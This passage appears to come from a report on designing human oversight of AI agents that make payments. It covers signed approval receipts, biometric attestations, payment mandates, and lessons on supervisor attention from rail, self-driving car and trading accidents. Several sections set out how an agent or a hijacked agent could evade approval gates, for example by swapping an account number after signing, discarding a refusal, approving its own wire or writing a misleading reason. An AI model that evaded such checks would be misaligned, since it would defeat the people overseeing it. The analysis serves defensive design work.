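If the agent swaps the account number after Chen has signed, the action hash no longer matches and the wire fails. If the company changes its policy at 17:23 to require a third approver, the two signatures also fail because they cover the old policy. A refusal is also signed and ends the attempt, so the agent can't quietly discard Chen's refusal and wait for an approval.

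One of the random numbers appears in both documents and is unique to this attempt. Suppose the agent proposes the same wire transfer twice within ten minutes. Chen approves the first attempt, but the other approver refuses it. On the second attempt, Chen refuses and the other approver approves. Without the shared number, a fraudster could combine the two approvals and claim that both people had agreed.

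The system must mark each approval as used so that it works only once. Schrock reports tests with Tamarin, a program that searches models of security protocols for attacks. When the modellers deliberately left this step out, Tamarin found a way to reuse the same receipt. The protection works only if servers share a record of used approvals. Two servers that answer to the same address but keep separate records could each send $2.4 million on the same approval.

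Sometimes the payment system can't finish its checks, for instance because the service that lists cancelled keys is down. The result is then "indeterminate", which must never count as a pass, because even one exception gives attackers a reason to take the service down.

The scheme blocks unapproved payments only if the payment system requires a valid receipt before sending money. The draft also allows a company to produce receipts purely for its auditors, in which case the wire transfer goes out whether or not anyone has signed. A valid receipt therefore doesn't prove that the payment required approval. Schrock wants receipts to state how the company enforces them, but his reference software does not do this yet.

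### Why the agent cannot approve its own wire

The draft bars the initiator, meaning whoever proposes the action, from being one of the approvers. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the agent could have it both request and approve the wire. The payment system enforces the rule by comparing identifiers. This check is simple and reliable, but it covers only the initiator on record, which is the agent. If the finance manager told the agent to prepare the wire, the rule as written would apparently still let her approve it. A company that wants an approver who had no part in the request has to write that into its own policy.

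The comparison also depends on the approver directory, a signed list of approvers and their keys. If the vendor that runs the approval software (called the operator in the draft) also controls this list, it can impersonate an approver such as Chen. It cannot forge a signature from Chen's key, but it can create a new key, list it under Chen's name, and sign with that. The payment system would then find a valid signature, matching hashes, and a listed approver, and could not detect that Chen was never involved.

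Schrock's remedy is for the customer to hold the key that signs the directory, preferably on a hardware device. If the operator runs the directory, a company administrator or a group of existing approvers must countersign each new entry. A verifier who sees only the operator's signature on the directory should treat the approval as an unproven claim by the operator, though Schrock admits that his reference software does not implement this yet. The remedy protects the company better than it protects outsiders, because a dishonest company could enrol an employee who does not exist. The supplier's bank still has to trust the company about who its approvers are.

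The July version of the Schrock draft claimed to bind "a named, accountable human approver" to an action. By August it claimed to bind only an enrolled approver key, and it now leaves whoever runs the directory to say which person holds that key. The smaller claim is the right one, because the mathematics only ever concerned the key.

### What the approver saw

Chen signs a hash, an unreadable string of characters, and relies on the screen to show which wire it stands for. If the software falsely shows a payment of $2,400 to a familiar supplier, Chen may unknowingly sign for $2.4 million to a stranger. Schrock considers this the gravest risk in the design and writes that a signature "does not prove what the signing surface rendered".

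He requires the signing software to build its display from the same data it hashes, never from a separate description. For the largest transactions, the amount and recipient must also appear on a second screen that the operator does not control. For example, the payment system could send them directly to the approver's phone. A company can also keep signed evidence of the text its software was supposed to display, but this evidence cannot show that the text reached the screen or that anyone understood it. Under the draft, a valid receipt is not "proof of human comprehension".

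The draft's own example has a related problem, because the agent's request protects sensitive data by including only a hash of the recipient's account number. Software that displays exactly what is in the request would show Chen the right amount next to a meaningless string. In the €48,000 fraud, only the changed account number could have revealed the fraud. So the second screen, or some other way of showing the real account number, seems necessary for any payment to a new account.

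The agent may also add a reason of up to 280 characters, such as "Exceeds my single-action limit; new beneficiary." This could help a busy approver, but an attacker who has taken over the agent can also write it. Schrock wants approvers to see the reason as plain text, clearly labelled as unverified and separate from the facts of the payment.

### What makes two approvers independent

If a second person must also approve, one mistake or one stolen key is not enough to authorize an action. EMILIA Protocol's *EP Architecture* (2026), a companion draft, presents approval by several people as the cryptographic form of the two-person rule. In the general version, called m-of-n, any m of n eligible people must approve. For example, a company might name three approvers and require two.

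Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of getting any one approver's key, independently of the others. If a wire needs both of two approvers, the attacker has a 0.01% chance of getting the keys he needs. If it needs any two of three, the chance rises to about 0.03%, because there are three possible pairs. Most companies would accept that increase because fewer wires would get stuck. If each approver has a 90% chance of answering within 15 minutes, there is an 81% chance that both of two will answer in that time and a 97% chance that at least two of three will.

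But the calculation is wrong if the keys share a weakness. Suppose one help-desk employee can replace any approver's key, and an attacker has a 1% chance of fooling him. The chance of losing both keys is then at least 1%, a hundred times the company's estimate.

The two approvers must also be different people. A launch room can ensure this by placing two key switches too far apart for one person to turn both at once. Software has no equivalent, because one person can sit at a desk with two phones. Schrock requires distinct approvers, but his rule compares enrolled identities, and he concedes that one person could control two of them. The rule also doesn't stop two approvers from colluding or someone from threatening one of them, though in those cases the receipt at least records names to investigate.

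Approvers also need to form their views independently. If both read the same misleading summary, the second signature adds little. Schrock describes a worse case, where dishonest approval software shows each approver a different reason for the same action. He requires every approver's document to give the identical reason. Newer verification software flags any difference, but the signatures remain valid. An approver who reports to the other may also sign whatever the boss has signed, and no protocol can detect that.

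### A living person at the start of the chain

A signature made with Chen's key does not prove that Chen was holding the device. *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026) addresses a related problem. Agents often get their authority indirectly. For example, a finance manager authorises a department's agent, which passes a narrower permission to an invoice agent, which may pass an even narrower one to a payment tool. The record of these permissions is called a delegation chain. It usually starts with a key or an account, but Zagarella wants it to start with a living person.

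His attestation is a signed statement that this person passed a biometric check when the authority was issued. It has these fields:

- **Subject:** a reference to the person's identity credential. The attestation contains no biometric data.
- **Liveness:** the number and kind of biometric checks, the level of assurance the issuer claims, and the time of the check.
- **Issuance nonce:** a unique number that ties the attestation to one grant of authority.
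- **Freshness:** how close in time the check must be to that grant.
- **Quorum:** optional, for grants that need m of n people.
- **Revocation:** an address where others can look up whether the attestation still holds.
- **Issuer and signature:** who vouches for all this.

The quorum rule requires a separate signed statement for each person's check, and a company may not use a single capture system to produce several of these statements for the same grant. Otherwise, one faulty or rigged system could fabricate the entire quorum. The issuer must still make sure that the statements are for different people.

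Anyone asked to carry out an action under such a chain must find the attestation, verify its signature and its link to the grant, check that it is recent enough and meets the quorum, and check whether anyone has revoked it. They must refuse the action if any check fails. Nobody along the chain can remove the attestation without breaking the signatures. However, the draft covers only chains presented as starting with a human, so a payment system that needs a human must itself require the attestation.

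The main problem for an oversight gate is timing. The finance manager might scan her face at 8:58 and give the agent its authority at 9:00, which meets the draft's freshness rule. The scan still meets that rule at midnight, when the agent sends a payment while she is asleep, because the draft measures freshness at the time of the grant, not the payment. The check can show who gave the agent its authority, which is valuable after something goes wrong, but it cannot show that anyone was there when the agent acted. OpenAI's withdrawn watch mode had the opposite weakness, since it responded to somebody being active on the page without establishing who.

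A company could narrow the gap by requiring a new, short-lived grant and a new biometric check for every payment, but this would amount to an action gate and cause the same interruptions. Revocation also gives an absent supervisor some control. If the manager wakes up and learns of the fraud, she can revoke the attestation, and every agent that depends on it loses its authority at the next check.

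Zagarella makes no claim about how good the face scan is. The draft "standardizes the interface, not the strength, of biometric verification", and leaves outside certification programmes to vet the issuers. A weak issuer and a strong one can therefore produce attestations that look much the same.

The two proposals could complement each other. Schrock leaves it to others to tie keys to real people, and a biometric check when Chen enrols a key would make it harder to put a false entry in the directory. Chen's signature on each wire would then link Chen to that action, which Zagarella's attestation does not do.

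Neither proposal is close to being a standard. Both are individual submissions that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed, and both authors work for companies, Schrock for EMILIA Protocol and Zagarella for Violet Shores. Schrock's draft went from version 06 in July to version 12 on 16 August, so anyone who claims to follow it should name the version. Its pre-action checking procedure has a single reference implementation and 27 test cases from the same source. Zagarella published a first version on 19 July and a second on 23 August. The August versions appear to be the latest of each draft.

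### Payments with nobody there

The payments industry is building records of approval for use whether or not the person is at the checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers both cases, called human-present and human-not-present transactions. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that promotes passkeys, AP2 records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what to buy, and a payment mandate covers how to pay. Each can start open, with a budget and conditions, and closes once the basket and amount are set.

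Kaushik writes that a closed mandate captures "the user's (or agent's) authorization", and whether it shows human oversight of a purchase depends on which of them closed it. A user who closes the mandate herself agrees to that purchase at that price. If the agent closes it, the user has agreed only to some limits, perhaps weeks earlier, and the agent has decided that the purchase falls within them. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is meant to let banks and merchants check what the user authorised without relying on anyone's private logs. It can show whether the agent stayed within its limits, but that doesn't mean the user was present to approve the purchase.

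Google and Mastercard have contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance. In April 2026 the alliance announced a working group on how agents authenticate themselves, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Another group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is working on the payment specifications. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists "clear boundaries between user-initiated and agent-initiated actions" among the first group's tasks, which is the distinction an auditor would need. These specifications are still in development.

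The members differ in emphasis. In the April announcement, Haider Iqbal of Thales called trust at the point of delegation critical. Nate Soffio of Prove Identity objected that trust "can't be built on one-time checks at delegation" and wanted each transaction to be traceable to a verified human. Prove sells identity checks, so it would benefit from more of them. For small purchases, such as reordering printer paper, a check at delegation is probably enough, since few people want to scan their face each time.

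If the finance manager had signed an open mandate in the spring to pay supplier invoices of up to €50,000, the fraudulent €48,000 payment would have fallen within it, and every signature would have passed verification. A company that wants a person to review such payments has to configure its payment system to refuse mandates that an agent closed.

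## Proving that the supervisor is paying attention

The finance manager could pass a biometric check and sign the €48,000 payment with her own key while thinking about her holiday. Instruments can only record behaviour that usually goes with attention, such as keeping a foot on a pedal or eyes on a screen, and people can do these things without paying attention. Railways and carmakers have worked on this problem for much longer than software companies, and accident investigators have documented how their solutions fail.

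### Five signals and what they miss

| Signal | What it measures | How someone can satisfy it without attending |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on a control | A force on a pedal or handle | The weight of a resting limb supplies the force |
| Periodic acknowledgement | A response to a prompt within a time limit | Answering becomes a habit |
| Steering input | A small turning force on the wheel | A hand rests on the wheel while the driver looks elsewhere |
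| Gaze | The direction of the head or eyes | The eyes point at the road while the mind wanders |
| A correct response to something in the task | Whether the person noticed that one thing | The person guesses, or catches one thing and misses the next |

The table lists the signals from weakest to strongest. Pressure on a pedal shows little more than that someone is in the seat. User activity, the signal behind OpenAI's withdrawn watch mode, is only slightly better. An acknowledgement requires someone awake enough to answer. Steering input shows that the driver has a hand on the control she would need in an emergency, but she can provide it without looking at the road. A camera that tracks her eyes can show whether she is looking, but not whether she has taken in what she sees.

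A correct response is the only sign of attention that depends on what the supervisor has noticed. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian before any alarm sounds must have seen the pedestrian. But on an empty road there is nothing to respond to, so hours can pass without evidence either way. A company can give supervisors something to respond to by placing known mistakes among real cases, though these seeded errors take some care to design.

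All of these signals can also wrongly mark an attentive person as inattentive. Sunglasses may hide a driver's eyes from the camera, and a driver who checks her mirror has looked away from the road for a good reason. If a gate keeps blocking people who are doing their job, they will look for a way to bypass it.

### The pedal at Waterfall

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train left Waterfall station in New South Wales, Australia, and accelerated at full power. It entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The official safety investigation, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, judged it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly because of a heart problem. A special commission of inquiry found that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs kept the dead-man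 pedal down after he collapsed, according to a summary of its findings in Research Data Australia.

The driver of such a train had to hold the pedal in a middle position or keep a handle twisted. Too little or too much pressure on the pedal cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. The three-position switch on an industrial robot's controller works on the same principle. But the pedal did not protect against a heavy driver whose legs stayed in place and kept it in the middle position. Investigators measured the pedals on this train and five others and found that pressing one into position took between 84 and 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 or 10 kilograms, while 39 to 54 newtons was enough to hold it there.

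The investigators then asked three police officers of the driver's build to act as an incapacitated driver in a simulator. A person heavier than 110 kg, with both feet forward on the pedal, held it in place with the weight of his legs alone. The dead driver had weighed about 118 kg. Tests on a moving train confirmed the result.

The railway had been warned about this in November 1988, the year these trains entered service, when an instructor told the project manager in writing that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the effect, and in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for someone heavier than 115 kg. The investigators found no evidence that anyone improved the pedal's safety function in the next 12 years. Drivers tested the pedal every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed it until a light came on. It kept passing,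 including in a functional test after the crash. These tests showed that an alert person could operate the pedal, but they didn't check whether it would detect a driver who couldn't, which was its purpose.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose. Investigators found wear marks consistent with this in all 29 of the other cars they sampled, although unofficial maintenance practices may have caused some of the marks. One reason may have been the injuries, similar to repetitive strain, that drivers reported from using the dead-man system. In a separate rail report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) also warns that the weight of the lower leg can hold such a pedal in place even if the driver is incapacitated.

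The railway's documents indicated that the designers had not intended the pedal to catch lapses of attention. For that, railways use a vigilance device, which the Waterfall train lacked. It works in a cycle:

1. The device waits for a set time. In modern versions, ordinary driving actions such as changing the power setting restart the wait.
2. If the driver does nothing, a light comes on.
3. If he ignores the light, an alarm sounds.
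4. If he ignores the alarm, the brakes come on.

About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and the moment the train passed a signal near the crash site. A vigilance device with a 60-second cycle would have started braking about eight seconds before the train reached that signal. A study for the special commission modelled the device already fitted to another fleet and concluded that it would have prevented the accident. The investigators still warned that a train can get into danger in less time than the shortest cycle, so a vigilance device cannot replace the pedal.

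Any gate that relies on periodic prompts can miss a lapse in attention between them. If an accounts agent sends a payment every ten seconds and prompts its manager every five minutes to confirm they are still there, it can send up to 30 payments after the manager dozes off and before the next prompt. The interval has to be shorter than the time in which serious harm can build up, and for fast software that may require more frequent prompts than a supervisor can tolerate.

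The railway also relied on a second person, a guard at the back of the train who could have applied the emergency brakes, but nobody had trained him to recognise a speeding train. He was probably very tired, and some guards were reluctant to challenge a driver. Adding a second supervisor therefore raises the same question of whether that person is paying attention.

### A supervisor looking at her phone in Tempe

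Waterfall involved a man who could not respond. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a healthy and trained supervisor was sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving test car that belonged to Uber. The car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the supervisor. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

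| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The supervisor looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects an object but never identifies it as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The car's software determines that a collision is imminent, but its design delays braking for a second so that the supervisor can take over |
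| About 1 | The supervisor looks up |
| 0.02 | She starts to steer |

She looked down for almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she hadn't.

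About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted its supervisor that the self-driving system was disengaging, and she took over within three seconds. Anyone who tested her by sounding an alert would have concluded that she was ready. But no alert warned her of the pedestrian, and she was there to notice such hazards without being prompted.

An alarm for long glances might not have prevented the crash. In the nearly three minutes before impact, she looked down 23 times. The longest glance lasted 6.9 seconds and only seven lasted three seconds or more, so an alarm set at seven seconds would never have sounded. One set at three seconds would have sounded repeatedly, and perhaps she would have put the phone away. But if she hadn't, the alarm during her final glance would have sounded about three seconds before impact, leaving her roughly one second to look up, understand the situation and brake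 hard. An alarm based on total time looking away would have sounded much earlier in the trip.

Uber already had the camera that could have revealed all this. Its managers said they made random spot checks of the footage, but the company could not document how often, and conceded that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 supervisors breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Because most checks followed a report, these figures are a poor measure of how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this supervisor's footage, and in late 2017 she had received a performance reward.

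About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The second person had mainly recorded unusual events, but could also watch the road and remind the supervisor of their duties. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the supervisor's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's ineffective oversight of its supervisors contributed to the crash.

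When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and required a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in that seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a manager, who examined the video. This is much stronger evidence of oversight than a camera whose recordings nobody watches. An auditor who hears that a company "monitors its operators by video" should ask how many hours of video somebody reviewed and how the company chose them.

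### Why people stop watching

The Tempe supervisor broke a clear rule, but people who follow the rules also find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals on their screens. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his experiment, in which a pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Observers had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double step, which happened twelve times in each half-hour at irregular intervals.

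In the first half-hour of a two-hour session, observers caught about 85% of the double steps. In the second half-hour they caught about 75%, and the figure fell only slightly after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement. It sets in quickly, even when people know they are being tested and have nothing else to do.

Mackworth's percentages don't show how many bad payments the manager would miss, because checking invoices in an accounts department differs from his laboratory task. Invoices are more varied than a moving pointer, which may help her stay alert. But she may see one fraudulent payment a year instead of 24 signals an hour, and spotting it takes judgment as well as eyesight.

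Later work suggested that the problem was more general. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, a 2008 review by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, rejects the idea that people miss signals because monitoring is too easy. The NTSB report draws on studies of a related effect, automation complacency, in which people check an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control, as well as in aviation crashes. People are worse at detecting failures when they are rare. Complacency is lower in simple tasks, which is one reason to give a supervisor a narrow question to answer. The NTSB itself concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

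Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why good engineering can make this worse. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The more reliable the machine, the less often the person practises the task, so her skills fade. She also loses track of what the machine is doing. When she has to step in, something unusual has happened, and she needs more skill than in normal operation.

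A more reliable agent can be safer even if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year and its supervisor catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. A better agent makes ten, but the supervisor has grown complacent and catches only 30%, so seven get through. If the company assumed that she still caught 80%, it would wrongly promise a regulator that only two would get through. Bainbridge's argument means that a company has to measure the supervisor's performance again each time the agent improves.

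### Tesla and the attempt to enforce attention

Carmakers have to deal with complacency in millions of customers with no special training. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes, according to its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*.

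Steering input is weak evidence that a driver is paying attention. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reported early findings on 11 crashes in which the car's data indicated that the driver's hands were on the wheel, yet the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision, and four gave none at all, so by the alert system's measure most of these drivers had been complying.

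NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the agency's Autopilot investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the driver had inadvertently switched off the steering function and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left a road with poor grip. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes the driver had at least five seconds to react and neither braked nor steered to avoid the hazard.

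NHTSA concluded that Tesla invited overconfidence by combining a "weak driver engagement system" with Autopilot, which did much of the driving and was easy to switch on. Foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The agency's figures show that the car often failed to detect inattention when it mattered. Because they come from crashes, they cannot show how often Autopilot drivers pay attention in general, or how many crashes attentive drivers avoided.

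In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had on US roads. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with more effective warnings. According to wording reproduced by Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, the update would also eventually suspend drivers from using the steering function if they repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility". Suspension makes continued use of the function conditional on heeding the warnings.

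Four months later, the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. The crash count alone can't show whether the update reduced the risk, because that depends on how far the updated cars had driven. The agency was also concerned that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could readily reverse it. The drivers who most need a safeguard against inattention are presumably the most likely to decline it.

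Attention has since shifted to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but still requires a fully attentive driver. In September 2026, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act after NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when the cabin camera could not see the driver properly, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Anyone designing a gate must decide whether the car should treat the driver as attentive or absent when the camera loses sight of the driver's eyes. The camera is hard to defeat only if the car treats the driver as absent. The videos don't show how common sleeping is, but if even one is genuine, a sleeping driver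 can sometimes get past the monitoring.

A crash in California on 13 October 2026 raised the same possibility. A Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active, though the car's data logs could show whether it was.

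Outsiders often lack such data. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three more fatal US crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly engaged, and how much redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn. "Engaged" means only that the system was on. It doesn't establish whether the system caused the crash or what the driver was doing.

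NHTSA is also examining nine crashes in which FSD failed to alert drivers quickly enough when fog or other poor conditions impaired its cameras, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes. A driver who relies on the car's alerts to know when to pay attention gets no warning when the car fails to detect its own limits.

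The problem is not limited to Tesla. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system was active. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the agency found Ford's driver monitoring had missed glances away from the road. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, an article on the website CarComplaints, one of the drivers, probably distracted by a navigation display, received two alerts to watch the road about half a minute before the crash but did nothing to avoid the stationary car ahead. Even when monitoring works, a driver may ignore its alerts, so the system needs a safe response for when that happens.

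UN Regulation No. 171 requires cars with driver-assistance systems of this kind to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate warnings if not. US federal rules do not even require such systems to record data during a crash, according to the NTSB.

### The case against watching the supervisor

Monitoring supervisors can catch inattention before it causes harm. In Tempe, regular review of the footage could have exposed the phone use before anyone died. The NTSB adds that the reviews could also have been used for coaching, since lapses of attention are to be expected in this job. Someone whose machine can injure other people has a weaker claim to be left unobserved than someone writing a memo.

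But a camera that follows a worker's eyes all day collects far more than her employer needs. It can reveal when she is tired or unwell, and how often she talks to a colleague. A manager may then use the data to rank staff or choose whom to dismiss. Employees can rarely refuse, so their consent means little. The cameras may also work less well for people who wear glasses or have certain eye conditions, and would then wrongly show them as inattentive.

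Research on vigilance also supports a less familiar objection to cameras. If hardly anyone can watch a reliable machine for hours without lapses, a camera will mostly record people failing at a task nobody should have given them. The company then has evidence to blame the worker for lapses caused by the design of the job. Shorter shifts, or a gate that requires a decision only when there is something to decide, might do more for safety than a camera.

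Some of these conflicts have practical solutions. Software on the supervisor's own device can analyse the video and delete it at once, keeping only a note when she looks away for more than a set time. The company can keep these notes from the people who decide on pay and promotion. Deleting the video makes it harder for an outsider to check the system, because nobody can later use the footage to confirm that the software was right. As a compromise, a company could keep short clips around each alert and delete them by a fixed date.

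The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, exclude physical states such as pain or fatigue from emotions, and give the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A camera that checks a train driver for drooping eyelids therefore appears to fall outside the ban. Software that is supposed to detect boredom or frustration in the finance manager's face is much more likely to be banned, and it is doubtful that preventing a fraudulent payment would count as a safety reason. Data protection law applies in either case, so monitoring that falls outside the ban may still be unlawful.

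### Reading an agent's screen

Suppose the company overcomes these obstacles and records where the finance manager looks while she reviews the agent's payments. The record is most useful for showing that she did not read something. If her eyes never reached the line with the supplier's new account number, she can't have checked it on that screen. If she spent four seconds on a 400-word summary, she read very little of it, because reading it all at 240 words a minute would take 100 seconds.

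Looking at the summary doesn't prove that the supervisor was paying attention. She could have looked at it for a hundred seconds while daydreaming. Even if she read every word, she may not have known that the account number had changed, or that a change of bank details is a common sign of fraud. An ordinary webcam may also be too imprecise to show whether she was looking at the account number or the line above it.

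Gaze is also less informative at a desk than in a car because the manager's best evidence may not be on the agent's screen. A driver's hazards are mostly on the road ahead, so looking away is usually bad, but the manager may need to check last year's invoice or phone the supplier. If she turns away to make that call, a system that measures attention by whether she is looking at the screen will record her as inattentive just when she is most likely to catch the fraud. A company that rewarded good gaze scores would discourage her from calling.

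A supervisor's response is better evidence of attention when it depends on the content she is reviewing. Before she approves a payment, for example, the system could require her to enter the supplier's account number from an earlier invoice, without showing her the new one, and then compare the two. She could not get the answer from the agent's summary, and the comparison would reveal a mismatch even if she was barely paying attention when she typed. This works for account numbers because the company knows in advance which detail matters. When an agent writes software or negotiates contracts, people may not know which line to ask about until after a mistake.

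## Giving the supervisor enough time and few enough decisions

Comparing an account number with last year's invoice takes the finance manager a minute or two, and phoning the supplier takes longer. These checks don't help if the agent can send the money in ten seconds, or if she has no time to do them because forty other requests are waiting. She needs to be able to act before the harm becomes irreversible, and to receive few enough requests that she can check each one properly.

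### Where the minutes go

Suppose the company has no gate on payments, and the manager can only stop the agent once something looks wrong. With invented but ordinary figures, the delay might build up like this:

1. Monitoring software checks new payments once a minute, so it may take 60 seconds to notice the changed bank details.
2. An alert goes to the manager's phone, and she looks at it 95 seconds later.
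3. She opens the payment and works out what has changed, which takes two minutes.
4. She spends 30 seconds deciding whether to stop the agent or call the supplier first.
5. She logs in and presses "stop", which takes 20 seconds.
6. The agent finishes the step it is on and halts 15 seconds later.

The total is 5 minutes and 40 seconds. She probably has hours to spare if the company sends its payments in one run at five o'clock, but if it uses instant transfers, the money left more than five minutes ago. A faster stop button would save at most 35 seconds, so the company should first look at how the alert reaches her and what information it contains.

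Oversight of this kind can prevent harm only if the whole delay is shorter than the time until the harm becomes irreversible. Otherwise the action has to wait for the supervisor, and the delay then affects only how late the payment is.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured this delay most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they need the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time runs from the alert, or the appearance of the hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

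The studies yielded 520 group averages, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. Individual drivers vary more than these averages do. In the slowest experiment, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3, so some probably needed half a minute.

Circumstances explain much of the range. Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to an alert with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, though few studies tested this. They were also a second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the studies tested each driver several times, so many published times are shorter than they would be for a driver taking over for the first time, as may happen in a real emergency.

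Drivers also took longer to respond when they had a larger time budget, by 1.35 seconds on average. They may have spent the extra time checking mirrors or adjusting their position, so a slow response can be a careful one. Some studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should give drivers enough time instead of trying to make them respond faster.

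A safety margin of 2.72 seconds would be too short, because crashes come from the slowest responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep, and the averages left out participants who never responded.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the international rule for automated lane keeping, requires the car to be able to stop by itself if the driver does not respond. IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems* describes the rule as giving drivers 10 seconds to take over, more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. Yet in a study for Britain's Department for Transport, some participants, who did not know about the limit, took longer than 10 seconds because they were slow or careful. Even putting the lid back on a pen could impair the takeover, and participants rarely checked their mirrors after the alert. The department saw these results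 as a reason to doubt whether 10 seconds is enough.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the person in charge of a car to assume control by the end of a "transition period" after the car issues a "transition demand". The definition doesn't set a number of seconds, which seems sensible because the right number depends heavily on the car and the road.

A driver taking over makes a familiar movement in response to a hazard she can usually see. The finance manager has to read something and think about it, so the driving figures are at best a lower limit on the time the manager needs.

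### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of faulty software, while its staff watched. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described what happened in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

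Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still had an old function, out of use since 2003, and the new type of order happened to activate it. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so it no longer stopped.

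Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others by mistake. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

From 8:01, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. The market didn't open until 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the missing code before any money was at risk. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

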